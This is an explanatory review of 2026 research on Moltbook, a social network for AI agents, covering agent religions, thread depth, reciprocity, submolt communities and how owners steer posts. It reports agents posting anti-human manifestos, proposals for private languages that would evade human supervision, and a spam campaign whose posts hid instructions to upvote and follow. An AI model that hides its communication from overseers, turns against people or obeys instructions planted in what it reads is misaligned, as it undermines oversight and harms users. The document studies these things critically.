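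*Mind Viruses (2026)*, which looks at whether ideas spread from agent to agent, finds that a single agent wrote most of the posts about the religion. Other agents also wrote some, and kept posting a little after the main poster slowed down. One post tells believers to carry the "Clawspel" to other websites and to approach agents that ask about memory or purpose. Still, the paper concludes that probably no idea spread on Moltbook the way a virus does. The religion also became a joke among people online, so some of its new followers may have heard about it from their owners.

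Manifestos against humans were rarer still. An agent named "evil" posted "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which called for the "total deletion" of human influence and received 2,966 comments. Another widely seen post, "We Did Not Come Here to Obey", rejected the idea that agents are tools and promoted a token called $SHIPYARD. Zhang and colleagues classified 13,644 posts (9.92%) as pro-human and 646 (0.47%) as anti-human, close to Li's 0.43%. They say much of the hostile material was satirical.

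But neither count can include Hackerclaw's flood, which had seven times as many posts as Zhang and colleagues found in total. The keywords may have missed the slogan "No more humans", or Moltbook may have deleted the posts before the data were collected. With the flood included, anti-human posts would be about a tenth of everything published by 31 January. For most purposes it is still better to leave the flood out, because thousands of copies from one account are evidence only of that account's behaviour.

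Some agents proposed private languages. *Autoreflection (2026)* lists a post from 31 January, "Moltspeak v0.1", which describes "a language designed by six agents who argued about whether it should exist". Screenshots of such posts caused alarm because a language that people can't read would make agents harder to supervise. But the proposals don't show that agents used these languages, and the agents posted them publicly in English. Automatic language detection found that 91.1% of the posts in Jiang and colleagues' data were in English and 4.0% in Chinese, so it's unlikely that a private language was widely used. A peer-reviewed study of agents' proposals for their own languages appeared in October 2026.

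### Who wrote about agents as a group

In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) searched posts from 19 April to 3 May 2026 for claims that AI agents are a group with common interests, which is different from asking what it is like to exist. They counted a post as a strong claim if it spoke for AI agents as a category and did at least two of three other things: described a situation agents share, set agents apart from others such as humans or AI companies, or stated what agents are owed, threatened by or obliged to do.

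Only 26 of the 227 authors in the main analysis made any such claim. Two authors produced 44% of the claims and five produced 62%. The claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about court rulings and regulation, compared with 3.0% of posts that were not about an outside event. But one author wrote 46% of the claims about legal matters, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the small number of cases.

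Two authors made 44% of the claims, but there were only 78 in total, so their share was about 34 posts. The labels are also not very reliable. Qwen3.5-397B, an Alibaba model, did the main coding, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet checked a sample of 100 posts. Claude confirmed only 19 of the 50 that Qwen had marked as strong claims, and agreement on strong claims was low, with a kappa of 0.37.

The most active tenth of authors wrote 78.1% of all posts during those two weeks, so an even spread of claims would have been surprising. Still, the uneven spread is a good reason to be wary of generalising about what "the agents believe". Cha and Kim compare the busiest claimants to the organisers of human movements, who persuade others to see an event as being about their group. They acknowledge that a few busy accounts with unusual prompts, or with models inclined to write this way, would produce the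 same data.

### Did the models learn it from forums and science fiction?

The most common explanation for the strange posts is that models reproduce what they were trained on. A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a large collection of text, which includes forum threads and stories about machines that become conscious. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Huamani that an agent instructed to post on Moltbook will write something like "a Reddit comment with AI tropes". Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, an early collection of notable posts, also raises the possibility that the AIs were imitating a social network.

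*What Do AI Agents Talk About? (2026)* puts more weight on the text in the model's context window, such as its personality file and the site's instructions. This fits well with Mollick's explanation. Training enables a model to write in many styles, and the context makes some of them more likely. A typical OpenClaw agent starts with a file containing the line "You're becoming someone", then fetches a page of posts in which other agents discuss their existence. A reflection on its own existence is a natural continuation of that text. The paper attributes the distress in some posts to training as well, since the models learned to describe their condition in language that came entirely from human experience.

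Some posts have obvious sources. One of the first on consciousness, from 28 January, is titled "Do AI Assistants Dream of Electric Sheep?", after Philip K. Dick's novel. The Church of MEOWL borrowed Skynet. The source is less obvious in a political post that praises Olaf Scholz for playing a long game as Germany's leader. Scholz had left office in May 2025, so the model was probably relying on training data from before then.

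Training data can't account for everything the agents wrote. The bug report about Moltbook's API concerned a site that did not exist when the models were trained. Prophets, tenets and scripture like the Church of Molt's are easy to find in older text, but its lobsters and moulting come from the assistant software, which was about two months old and had been called Moltbot for only two days. These details must have come from the models' context or from a person.

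Zhang and colleagues found about 21 pro-human posts for every anti-human one. This balance is hard to explain by science fiction alone, because many stories about AI involve rebellions. A likely reason for it is that after the initial training on existing text, companies train their models further to be helpful and agreeable assistants.

Zerhoudi and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that some of the agents' habits come from the models. About 62% of agents described themselves in their profiles in terms of AI or technology, and the agents' agreeable tone and uniform vocabulary persisted through six changes to Moltbook's instructions. However, there was little reason for these habits to change, because the new instructions dealt with topics such as posting limits, cryptocurrency and how often to visit, and none told agents to describe themselves differently or be less agreeable.

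A better test would be to give the same models the same personality files and ask them to write for a forum of AI agents, without showing them any posts from Moltbook. If they wrote about consciousness roughly as often as the agents on Moltbook did, their training and instructions would be enough to explain the theme. If they did so only after reading other agents' posts, influence between agents would matter more. Another test could vary the training data, for example by removing stories about AI to see whether the manifestos disappeared, but only a company or laboratory that trains models could do this.

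Agents' posts about their own memory can be checked in a different way. An agent that complains of gaps between sessions may be repeating a familiar idea, or it may be describing its actual setup. Researchers could give some agents long-term notes and others none, then compare what the agents write with what they can retrieve. If the complaints were equally common in both groups, that would favour the training-data explanation. If they closely matched each agent's setup, the agents would be doing more than repeating fiction, though an accurate report about a memory file would still not show that the agent was conscious.

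## Whether the agents held conversations and formed communities

Agents on Moltbook wrote millions of comments, but few comments led to an exchange, and most agents never commented. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments up to 31 July. Of the 183,565 agents who wrote them, only 45,507, about a quarter, ever commented. The paper compares Moltbook with six months of Reddit activity from 2008, starting when Reddit first let users create their own communities. In that period, 41% of Reddit's active users commented. Moltbook still had more comments per post (5.5 against 2.9) because its commenters averaged 390 comments each, compared with 62 on Reddit. Spam bots account for part of Moltbook's average.

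### Four measures on a small example

Suppose agent A writes a post, and agents B, C and D each comment on it. A then answers B's comment, and nobody writes anything else.

The comments by B, C and D have a depth of 1, because they reply directly to the post. A's answer to B has a depth of 2, so the mean depth is 1.25. Only B's comment got an answer, so 75% of the comments went unanswered.

To measure reciprocity, researchers draw a link from each agent to every agent it has replied to, however many times it did so. Here the links run from B to A, from C to A, from D to A and from A to B. Two of the four have a link going back the other way, so reciprocity is 0.5. (A and B are one pair but contribute two returned links, which matters for one of the figures below.)

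The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the agents contribute, and as with upvotes, 0 would mean perfect equality. A wrote two things and the others wrote one each. Comparing each agent's output with that of all four agents, including itself, gives 16 differences. The coefficient is the average of these differences divided by twice the average output, which comes to 0.15. If A had written 17 things and the others still one each, it would be 0.6.

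### Wide, shallow threads

Over the eight months to October, bigger discussions on Moltbook were wider but hardly any deeper. De Marzo and colleagues found that in discussions with at least 25 comments, the deepest comment was typically at depth 3 and rarely beyond 7. When the number of comments doubled, the depth rose by only about 7%, while the number of comments at the widest level roughly doubled. These figures exclude posts with 100 or more comments, because the crawl may have missed parts of those threads. Such posts are only 0.5% of the total but hold about 62% of all comments.

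Holtz found that 93.5% of comments in Moltbook's first three and a half days got no reply. The mean comment depth was 1.07 and the maximum was 5. Earlier research that Holtz cites found that Reddit threads commonly reach a depth of 10 or more when a conversation develops.

Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 85.6% of the threads in their data were flat, meaning that no comment received a reply. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions were flat. Most of the gap probably comes from thread size. De Marzo and colleagues counted only discussions with at least 25 comments, while the median thread in the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues had two commenters, and a thread with a single comment is always flat. Agents did reply to one another in busy threads, but they soon stopped.

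The agent that wrote the post commented under it in only 8.6% of threads that had comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite research in which 30–40% of Reddit posters took part in their own threads. One exception on Moltbook is a thread from August that Di Ciocco and colleagues reproduce in part. The agent neo_konsi_s2bw got 2,273 comments on a post about how agents learn, and it replied to at least one of them.

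| | Holtz, to 31 January | Zerhoudi and colleagues, to 9 March |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one comment | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Median wait for the first comment | 24 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Deepest comment | 5 | 47 |
| Reciprocity | 19.7% | 3.3% |

The share of posts with a comment fell mostly because posting grew much faster than commenting, and the minting commands that filled m/general gave other agents little to reply to. It has not recovered much since. Counts from De Marzo and colleagues imply a share of about 44% for the period to October.

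Zerhoudi and colleagues take the short wait for a first comment as a sign of automated responders that don't react to a post's content. Short waits would be likely on a site this busy even without such responders. If the 6,159 agents in Holtz's data each checked the site every four hours, at different times, one would arrive about every two seconds, so some agent would see a new post almost at once. However, a tenth of the first comments in the later data came within six seconds, which leaves a model little time to read a post and write an answer.

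The same paper tried to measure whether comments engage with what they reply to. A classifier trained on human debates found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases and disagreement in only 0.01%. But the analysis covered first comments by the 20 most active agents, the accounts most likely to be posting spam. De Marzo and colleagues used a cruder method on far more data and found that about 36% of the discussions they checked had at least one comment containing a term from a list of disagreement words. Agents probably disagreed much more often than the 0.01% figure suggests, although a word such as "but" or "wrong" can appear in a comment that disagrees with nobody.

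### How often agents replied to each other

Holtz's reciprocity of 0.197 means that when one agent had replied to another, there was about a 20% chance that the other had ever replied back. The median agent received replies from six others but replied to only one, because a small group of commenters replied to large numbers of agents. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li and colleagues counted the same kinds of links up to 4 February and also described reciprocity as low.

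Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 3.3% of the links in the longer data are reciprocal. They count 18,855 reciprocal links out of 1,151,825, which would be 1.6%. The 3.3% is right only if 18,855 is the number of pairs that replied to each other, since each pair contributes two reciprocal links.

Another study from February found a reciprocity of 1.09%, about an eighteenth of Holtz's figure. It counted different links, used a sample of the comments and covered a longer period than Holtz did, so the gap doesn't show that agents became less likely to reply to each other.

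Reciprocity depends on which interactions are counted as links. In the example with four agents, counting only comments on posts would leave out A's answer to B and lower reciprocity from 0.5 to 0. Sampling also lowers the figure. Suppose two agents have each replied to the other once, and a researcher has a random fifth of all comments. If one of the two replies is in the sample, there is only a one in five chance that the other is too. If every reciprocal pair were like this, a true reciprocity of 0.197 would be measured as about 0.04.

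A longer period gives agents more time to reply, but it also brings in more agents that commented a few times and left. The second effect seems to have been stronger on Moltbook, given the 3.3% over 40 days, although the comment flood of 5 February also added many one-way links. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that tens of thousands of agents stayed for less than two weeks, while hundreds stayed for three months or more.

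Comparisons with people are less exact than they look. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% for Moltbook with 22% for Twitter, but the Twitter figure counts accounts that follow each other, which they can do without having a conversation.

Di Ciocco and colleagues avoid this problem by applying one method to both Moltbook and Reddit. They counted how often each possible pattern of links appeared in groups of three accounts. In one pattern, an account comments on two others, which neither reply nor comment on each other. This pattern made up a larger share on Moltbook than on Reddit, where patterns with replies in both directions were more common. The researchers call Moltbook's style "broadcast-like".

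That comparison gives a lot of weight to the busiest accounts. An agent that comments on 1,000 others, none of which reply or have links among themselves, produces nearly half a million groups with the one-way pattern. A few spam bots could therefore account for much of the difference between the sites. But the other measures show a difference in the same direction, and not all of them have this weakness. I think the low reciprocity is real, and most of these datasets support that conclusion, though exactly how low it is depends heavily on the method.

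### What looked like a human forum

Some large-scale patterns on Moltbook resemble those on sites for people. Most posts got few or no comments while a few got thousands, and most submolts were quiet while a few were very busy. Researchers call such distributions heavy-tailed because extreme cases are far more common than in a distribution like that of people's heights.

In Holtz's data, more than 97% of the agents in the reply network were in a single connected group, and the shortest chain between two of them averaged 2.91 links. Holtz warns against drawing strong conclusions from this. Short chains can arise in any network with a few widely connected members, even if nobody holds a conversation.

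Attention to posts also faded in a familiar way. De Marzo and colleagues measured the average percentage by which a post's comment count grew each half hour. Ten hours after posting, this growth was about a seventeenth of what it had been at one hour. Posts from all seven months from February to August followed nearly the same curve. By the end of the first day, a typical post had 98.3% of the comments it would have after three days.

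Activity was more unequal on Moltbook than on Reddit. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five submolts with the subreddits of the same name (consciousness, philosophy, offmychest, technology and trading) over the two weeks to 9 February. The Gini coefficient for activity was 0.84 on Moltbook and 0.47 on Reddit. The top 1% of agents wrote 47.7% of the posts and comments, compared with 13.5% for the top 1% of Reddit users. The busiest agent wrote 4,219, while the busiest Reddit user wrote 216.

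Reddit's Gini coefficient is low partly because many of its users contributed only once. About 63% wrote a single item in those two weeks, compared with 42% on Moltbook, and users who each write one item are perfectly equal. The inequality on Moltbook does not appear to be specific to these five submolts, since Holtz found almost the same value, 0.839, for the whole site.

De Marzo and colleagues again found several patterns from the launch period in the data to October: attention faded, submolts were uneven in size, and upvotes grew slowly with discussion size. Two other results did not hold. At launch, the number of comments per post followed a power law, in which a tenfold increase in comments always makes a post rarer by the same factor. Over the longer period, very large discussions were rarer than a power law predicts. Thread depth clustered around one typical value at launch but around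 two typical values later.

### Votes

On Moltbook, a post with ten times as many comments has about six times as many upvotes on average, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. De Marzo and colleagues describe average upvotes as growing with the number of comments raised to the power 0.79 on Moltbook and about 1 on Reddit.

The explanation for this has to involve something that changes as discussions grow. A general reluctance to upvote would reduce upvotes on every post by the same proportion, so a post with ten times the comments would still have ten times the upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues tested four possible explanations.

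Subtracting downvotes, which were only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes, barely changed the exponent, so large discussions attracting more downvotes probably doesn't explain why it was below 1. Agents voting for well-known authors, whatever the discussion, did not fully explain it either. Authors with more karma got more upvotes, but when the researchers split the authors into three groups by karma, the exponent stayed below 1 in each group, from 0.91 for the lowest third to 0.67 for the highest.

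The researchers also considered whether timing could explain the result. If votes stopped early while comments kept arriving, older posts would have few votes relative to their comments. Votes did arrive slightly earlier than comments, but comparing posts at the same age still gave an exponent of about 0.67. Finally, the researchers considered disagreement, since an objection may draw replies without drawing approval. If this were the cause, the exponent should have been higher in discussions where agreement outweighed disagreement, but it was slightly lower.

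De Marzo and colleagues do not identify the cause. Repeated commenting is one possible explanation that these tests don't cover. An agent can comment on a post as often as it likes but can presumably upvote it only once, so if large discussions contain more repeat commenters, they will have fewer upvotes per comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 39.5% of threads with comments, a single agent other than the post's author wrote more than half of the comments. Counting different commenters instead of comments would be a simple way to test this explanation.

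Moltbook differs more clearly from Reddit in having almost no downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues say downvotes make up about 10–20% of votes on Reddit, but they cite no source. Among 6.7 million comments on Moltbook, 97.3% had no upvotes, and there were only 1,084 downvotes in total. Votes therefore did little to hide bad comments, which is one of their main uses on Reddit.

### Whether submolts were communities

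Moltbook had thousands of named sections, called submolts, but they may not all have been communities. One sign of a community is that its members talk about a particular subject, and by this standard the submolts were weaker than the subreddits of 2008.

Di Ciocco and colleagues converted post titles into embeddings and averaged them for each community. The distance between a community's average and its name was 0.552 on Moltbook and 0.461 on Reddit, so Moltbook's post titles matched their community names less closely. The match on Moltbook got worse over the six months. Submolts were also closer to one another than subreddits were, with average distances of 0.615 and 0.662.

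The paper then grouped communities that shared unusually many commenters. On Reddit, communities in the same group had an average similarity in subject of 0.609, against 0.344 when the researchers shuffled the groups. People who comment on one programming forum, for example, tend to comment on others. On Moltbook the similarity was 0.426, against 0.347 for shuffled groups, so knowing which submolts share commenters reveals only a little about their subjects. This fits with the poor results of recommendation algorithms designed to learn each agent's tastes.

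Goyal and colleagues suggest that submolts looked alike partly because the same agents wrote in several of them and carried their style from one to another. In their data, 33.8% of agents wrote in more than one of the five submolts, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users in the matching subreddits. (The five submolts made up a much larger share of early Moltbook than the subreddits did of Reddit, so some of this difference is due to the choice of communities.) A classifier that guessed which of the five communities a text came from was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit. After the researchers removed everyone who wrote in several communities, it was right 80.2% of the time on Moltbook and 73.5% on Reddit.

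This doesn't show that the remaining agents formed a community, because a classifier would easily place a script that posts market prices in m/trading all day. Another classifier, given texts by 50 authors, identified the right author 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit. Fixed personality files or templates would make agents this easy to recognise.

Di Ciocco and colleagues found that agents concentrated their comments in fewer communities than Reddit users who commented equally often, which seems to contradict the overlap. The likely explanation is m/general, which had about ten times the activity of any other submolt and is not one of the five that Goyal and colleagues studied. An agent can write nearly all its comments in m/general and still visit two of those five.

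The agents also wrote differently from people in similar communities. Goyal and colleagues found that posts on Moltbook used "I" and related words 72% less than posts on Reddit, and words for negative emotions 64% less. They also compared how the two sites used 15 central terms for each subject, on a scale where 0 means identical average usage. The gap was largest in offmychest, where people on Reddit confess private troubles, at 0.345, compared with 0.076 for trading.

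### Did the agents change one another?

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines whether agents on Moltbook picked up the site's habits, as people who join a forum often do. It defines socialization as a change in an agent's behaviour from sustained interaction with other agents, beyond any change that would have happened anyway. The data cover 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February.

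The paper represents posts as embeddings and runs three main tests on individual agents:

- For every agent with at least ten posts, it compares the first half of the posts with the second half. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.
- It takes blocks of ten posts by the same agent and picks out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst. It then checks whether the next ten posts resemble the successful ones more. The results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.
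- It compares the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer to the post it had commented on, beyond what a comparison with random posts from the same day would give.

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the agents interacted without influencing one another. They also found no lasting leaders, as the agents at the centre of the reply network changed from day to day. The researchers published 45 posts asking for recommendations of notable agents or posts. Of these, 15 got comments and only one got valid recommendations, which conflicted with each other.

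It seems fair to put limited weight on the 45 posts, because an unknown account asking for names is easy to ignore. The three tests are stronger evidence, but they could miss some kinds of influence. Averaging over 20 posts hides an effect that lasts for one or two, and a fetched post might affect an agent only that long before it drops out of the agent's context. The third test includes only agents with at least 40 posts, and an agent that posted that much within twelve days was unusually active and perhaps a script. In the test of votes, an agent could learn from its scores only if it looked at them, and the data don't show which agents did.

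*Attraction, Not Adaptation* covers a longer period and reaches what sounds like the opposite result, that submolts developed their own ways of writing. It studies 42 submolts with at least 500 posts and 50 agents each, and leaves out m/general. Between the first and last weeks, the average difference between the vocabularies of two submolts rose from 0.39 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 means that both use every word equally often. Of 861 pairs of submolts, 816 moved apart. (The paper gives its period as 100 days to 6 May but labels the last week as week 22, which is the end of May, so the exact length is unclear.)

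In 23 of the 42 submolts, posts became more alike to one another, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. In eight others, including m/introductions and m/memory, posts became significantly less alike. Posts were more likely to converge in small, specialised submolts than in large, general ones.

A submolt's posts can become more alike because its members change how they write, because newcomers already write like the existing members, or because members who write differently leave. To separate these explanations, the paper's first test included only agents active in at least ten of the weeks studied. Their posts did not become more alike, even in submolts that were converging overall, which counts against the first explanation.

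It then compared newcomers' first posts with the average post in the submolt they had joined and in a random other submolt. The similarity was 0.47 for the submolt they had joined and 0.34 for the random one. Finally, it found that agents whose posts were closer to the submolt's average stayed only about two days longer (3.69 weeks against 3.40).

The two papers agree that agents that stayed on Moltbook did not gradually come to write like those around them, and that the site as a whole did not become uniform. Li, Li and Zhou looked for convergence across all of Moltbook, so they could not have seen a few dozen submolts developing separately. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* covers only 377,018 of 3.1 million posts, and most agents never wrote in any of the 42 submolts it studied.

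The evidence for attraction has a serious weakness, though. An agent usually knows which submolt it is posting in and may have just read several posts there, so its first post could match the submolt because it has already adjusted to them. This would be adaptation, but much faster than the kind the paper tests for. The paper checks whether agents' profile descriptions explain the match and finds that they account for just 5.6% of the variation. But first posts were closer to the submolt than the descriptions were, as would also be expected if agents adjusted before writing.

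Copied advertisements could produce some of the same results. The submolt that converged fastest was m/usdc, named after a cryptocurrency, and its newcomers also matched it most closely. If many accounts post versions of one advertisement, the submolt becomes more uniform and every new account seems to fit in from the start. Sample size may also explain part of the growing difference in vocabulary, because small samples of text tend to look more different than they really are, and the number of weekly posts on Moltbook fell over the months.

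Di Ciocco and colleagues found that post titles in different submolts became more similar in meaning towards the end of July. This seems to conflict with the growing difference in vocabulary, but the other study compared the words in whole posts, and two submolts can use different words for similar subjects. Di Ciocco and colleagues also included hundreds more submolts, and most of the change they saw came after the other study's data end.

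An agent's earlier posts elsewhere would be better evidence than its first post in a submolt of whether it was drawn to a community that matched its style. If agents were already writing philosophically in m/general before they joined m/philosophy, they probably brought the style with them, but if they started only once they joined, the submolt's name or the posts they read there probably prompted it.

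## The ways people could steer what agents posted

People could influence what an agent posted in several ways, as could the posts it had just read. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agents for businesses, as telling MIT Technology Review that "nothing happens without explicit human direction." This is true of setting up an agent, but it overstates people's control over posting. An agent that wakes on its timer and comments on three new posts may be answering posts its owner has never seen, and its only direction from the owner may be a file from weeks earlier. At the other extreme, a person can type and send a post without using a model.

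The table lists the main channels, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Channel | What the person supplies | What the model supplies | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested topics | a few lines in the skill file, the same for every agent | the choice of topic and the whole post | the skill file itself, which is public |
| Personality file | a character, interests and rules | the subject and wording of each post | a consistent style, but not the file |
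| Request | the subject of a post | the wording | sometimes an unusual posting time |
| Dictated text | the wording | the command that sends it | sometimes an unusual posting time |
| Posting with an API key | the wording and the command | nothing, or the answer to Moltbook's puzzle | sometimes an unusual posting time |
| Many accounts | a script, with either finished text or a prompt | nothing, or varied wording | volume, timing, repeated text, similar names |

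Running many accounts comes last because of its reach. It doesn't necessarily give a person closer control over any single post.

### Topics suggested by Moltbook

Moltbook's skill file listed three ideas for posts: something the agent had helped its human with that day, a tricky problem it wanted advice on, or a discussion about life as an agent. The people running the site could edit this one file to influence every agent that read it.

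Li searched 226,938 posts from the first two weeks for phrases resembling these suggestions and found them in 5,585, or 2.46%. Just over half of the matches were about life as an AI. The matching posts averaged 38.16 upvotes, compared with 7.74 for all other posts, and 23.45 comments, compared with 16.86.

The upvote figure makes the advantage look bigger than it was for a typical post. A few very popular posts can raise an average a lot, and 22 posts with 7,858 upvotes each, the highest count in the data Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, would be enough to produce the whole gap. Li also ran a rank-based test, which is less sensitive to such posts. It implies that a matching post had more upvotes than a randomly chosen other post about 63% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no advantage. Li labelled 52.5% of the other posts as promotional, compared with 16.6% of the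 matching ones, so part of the advantage may come from matching posts being advertisements less often.

A match doesn't show that the skill file prompted a post. Li's search terms included "need advice" and "being an AI", which an agent could easily write without any suggestion. An agent could also follow a suggestion without using any of the search terms.

The phrase "my human" was much more common than the suggested topics, and the skill file may not be its only source. OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md also calls the owner "your human" several times in the spring 2026 version that Wilson and colleagues reproduce. If the January version did too, many agents had this phrase in their context before they visited Moltbook.

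### The personality file

An owner can write a SOUL.md once and influence everything the agent posts afterwards. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues is the best evidence of how strong this influence can be. One of their thirteen agents kept the default settings and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others had a different SOUL.md, four ran on a different model, and four had additional rules in AGENTS.md. These rules either encouraged the agent to act freely or told it to be cautious, and either did or didn't let it keep notes between sessions. Each agent ran for about 400 sessions over a week.

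The researchers measured the average length of each agent's posts and comments, the number of question marks per 100 sentences, and the number of phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but" per 100 sentences.

| Agent | What differed from the default | Words | Questions | Disagreement phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | nothing | 91.9 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Oracle | personality: cryptic and brief | 9.3 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
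| Explainer | personality: warm and thorough | 261.5 | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Contrarian | personality: argues against consensus | 122.1 | 23.4 | 32.7 |
| Mirror | personality: adapts to others' tone | 84.3 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Opus 4.7 | model | 215.9 | 2.1 | 16.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | model | 190.9 | 1.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | model | 95.6 | 0.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | model | 144.5 | 2.6 | 13.6 |
| Maverick | rules: free to act, with memory | 89.0 | 18.6 | 6.3 |
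| Sentinel | rules: cautious, with memory | 84.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Drifter | rules: free to act, no memory | 66.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Ghost | rules: cautious, no memory | 93.2 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the personality file matters most. Explainer wrote about 28 times as much per post or comment as Oracle, while the wordiest model wrote only a little over twice as much as the tersest. The additional rules hardly changed how much agents wrote, although Maverick asked far more questions than the control agent.

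However, the researchers chose personalities that were as different as possible, and they wrote some of the behaviour they measured into the files. Oracle's file contains the lines "Never ask questions" and "One precise sentence beats a paragraph." So the experiment shows that a model follows plain instructions about style for a week, even while it reads thousands of posts by other agents. It's less informative about agents whose owners wrote a vague paragraph about curiosity, or about how much a file determines an agent's opinions and subjects.

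The comparison between personality and model also has a flaw. At every visit, the control agent and the four personality agents were told to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the agents on other models were told only to engage with the platform. The agents on other models therefore differed from the control agent in both model and instructions. The repeated reminder may also have given the personality files more influence than they would have in ordinary use. With only one agent per setting, chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

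Other users can't see an agent's SOUL.md file, so they can easily mistake its effects for those of the model. Oracle asked no questions because its file forbade them, but GPT-5.4 also asked none with the default file.

Sometimes an agent describes its instructions. The Independent quotes an agent called Fred_OC, which said it respected the posts about consciousness but would rather automate its owner's work: "My mandate is simple: generate revenue, automate everything, protect my human's time." The owner probably wrote something like this in a configuration file, but the model could also have expanded a much shorter instruction. Some owners also let their agents edit SOUL.md. Wilson and colleagues did not, because they wanted to keep the personalities from drifting.

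### Requests, approval and dictated text

An owner can also ask an agent, in their usual chat, to post about a particular subject, and the model then writes the text. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, described this to Fortune as a middle category between posts by people and posts by AI.

The line between requesting a post and dictating one isn't sharp. The Daily Dot reported that at the start of February, an X user shared screenshots of how they had directed their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". The user could have given the bot only the subject and left the model to come up with the details, or typed the plan for the bot to send, and either method could produce the same post on Moltbook.

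In either case, the instruction stays in a private chat and Moltbook receives only the finished text. The main clue that a person requested a post is its timing, because an agent acting on a request may post outside its usual schedule. Li used this to estimate how many agents people were steering. But if an owner asks the agent to post at its next heartbeat, the timing looks normal.

A person can also steer an agent by deciding which of its drafts to publish. In The Star's *What do AI chatbots discuss among themselves?* (2026), the reporter's agent, EveMolty, ran on ChatGPT. The agent wrote every word and got very little direction on topics, but the reporter approved each message before it went public. If an owner rejects most drafts, the remaining posts reflect the owner's taste even though a model wrote all of them. Approval also makes posting times irregular, because the agent must wait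 for a person to review each draft. A method based on timing could therefore mistake an agent that chooses its own subjects for one that posts on request.

A post's wording is weak evidence that a person dictated it. Li thinks a person probably composed the announcement that opened the Church of Molt, because it is deliberately absurd and sets out exactly 63 seats for prophets. Li also says that an early post on consciousness, which links error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, is consistent with careful human writing. Both judgements may be right, but language models can also easily write absurd announcements and link distant subjects.

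Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, connected his own agent to Moltbook. According to Platformer, its posts were much like those of other agents. This suggests that an agent can produce typical Moltbook posts without a person dictating them, though it doesn't show who wrote the famous ones.

### The traced screenshots

Stewart also investigated three widely shared screenshots in which agents seemed to be planning to communicate in private. An earlier article in Fortune (2026) reports that two of them were linked to accounts belonging to people who were marketing AI messaging apps, and that the third showed a post that didn't exist. Reason (2026) adds that in one of the two, an agent whose owner was marketing an app for messages between AIs proposed that agents create their own language.

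Stewart could make this connection because an agent's profile shows the X account of the owner who claimed it. The owners had a motive, since a public debate about whether agents need private messages is publicity for a messaging app. Stewart concluded that people had written or at least directed some of the viral posts, according to The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*.

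The profile doesn't show which channel an owner used. The owners may have dictated the posts, asked for them, put the product in a personality file, or even influenced the posts without intending to. An agent that helps market a messaging app is likely to have the app in its notes and recent conversations, and could bring it up on Moltbook without being asked. Unintended influence seems less likely for posts that served the owners' business so well, but Stewart's evidence doesn't rule it out.

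Reason says only that the post in the third screenshot may never have existed. Someone could have faked the image without involving Moltbook or its agents. But the post could also have been deleted, and searching the site afterwards can't always distinguish a deleted post from one that never existed.

Stewart's findings are a good reason to distrust screenshots, especially those that help sell something. They are weaker evidence about Moltbook as a whole, since people had shared these three because they were alarming. Agents did publish other proposals for private languages, such as "Moltspeak v0.1".

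### Posting without an agent

A person can bypass the model by sending text to Moltbook's API. Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* notes that people can type the commands meant for agents into a terminal themselves. Wired reporter Reece Rogers posed as an agent on the site and found it fairly easy with ChatGPT's help, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare* reports that someone also published a program on GitHub that let people post without using an agent or typing commands.

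Slashdot's *A Security Researcher Went 'Undercover' on Moltbook* quotes a security professional who posed as a bot and found that the agents "didn't seem to notice a human among them". When the researcher tried to make a genuine connection, the agents responded with silence or spam. One bot invited the researcher to join a digital church, and others asked for a cryptocurrency wallet. The researcher may be the one who wrote Tenable's report, so this may not be a separate test.

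This is weak evidence that the disguise was convincing, because most comments on Moltbook got no reply anyway. The agents also received each comment as text, with no record of how the author wrote it, and most had no instructions to look for people.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* notes that the site couldn't tell whether a post came from an agent or a person. The puzzle that Moltbook introduced in February made posting by hand more tedious but didn't prevent it. Until Moltbook reset its keys, people could also use the ones leaked from its database to post as someone else's agent.

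### One person with many accounts

One person with a script can publish more posts than thousands of ordinary agents. *When Agents Talk*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), describes two spam campaigns on 31 January that together produced 7,179 posts. Both campaigns used the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman. The larger one repeated the slogan "No more humans", and 4,999 of its posts appeared in one minute, at 16:06 UTC. The other campaign's posts contained cheerful greetings and hidden instructions to upvote and follow.

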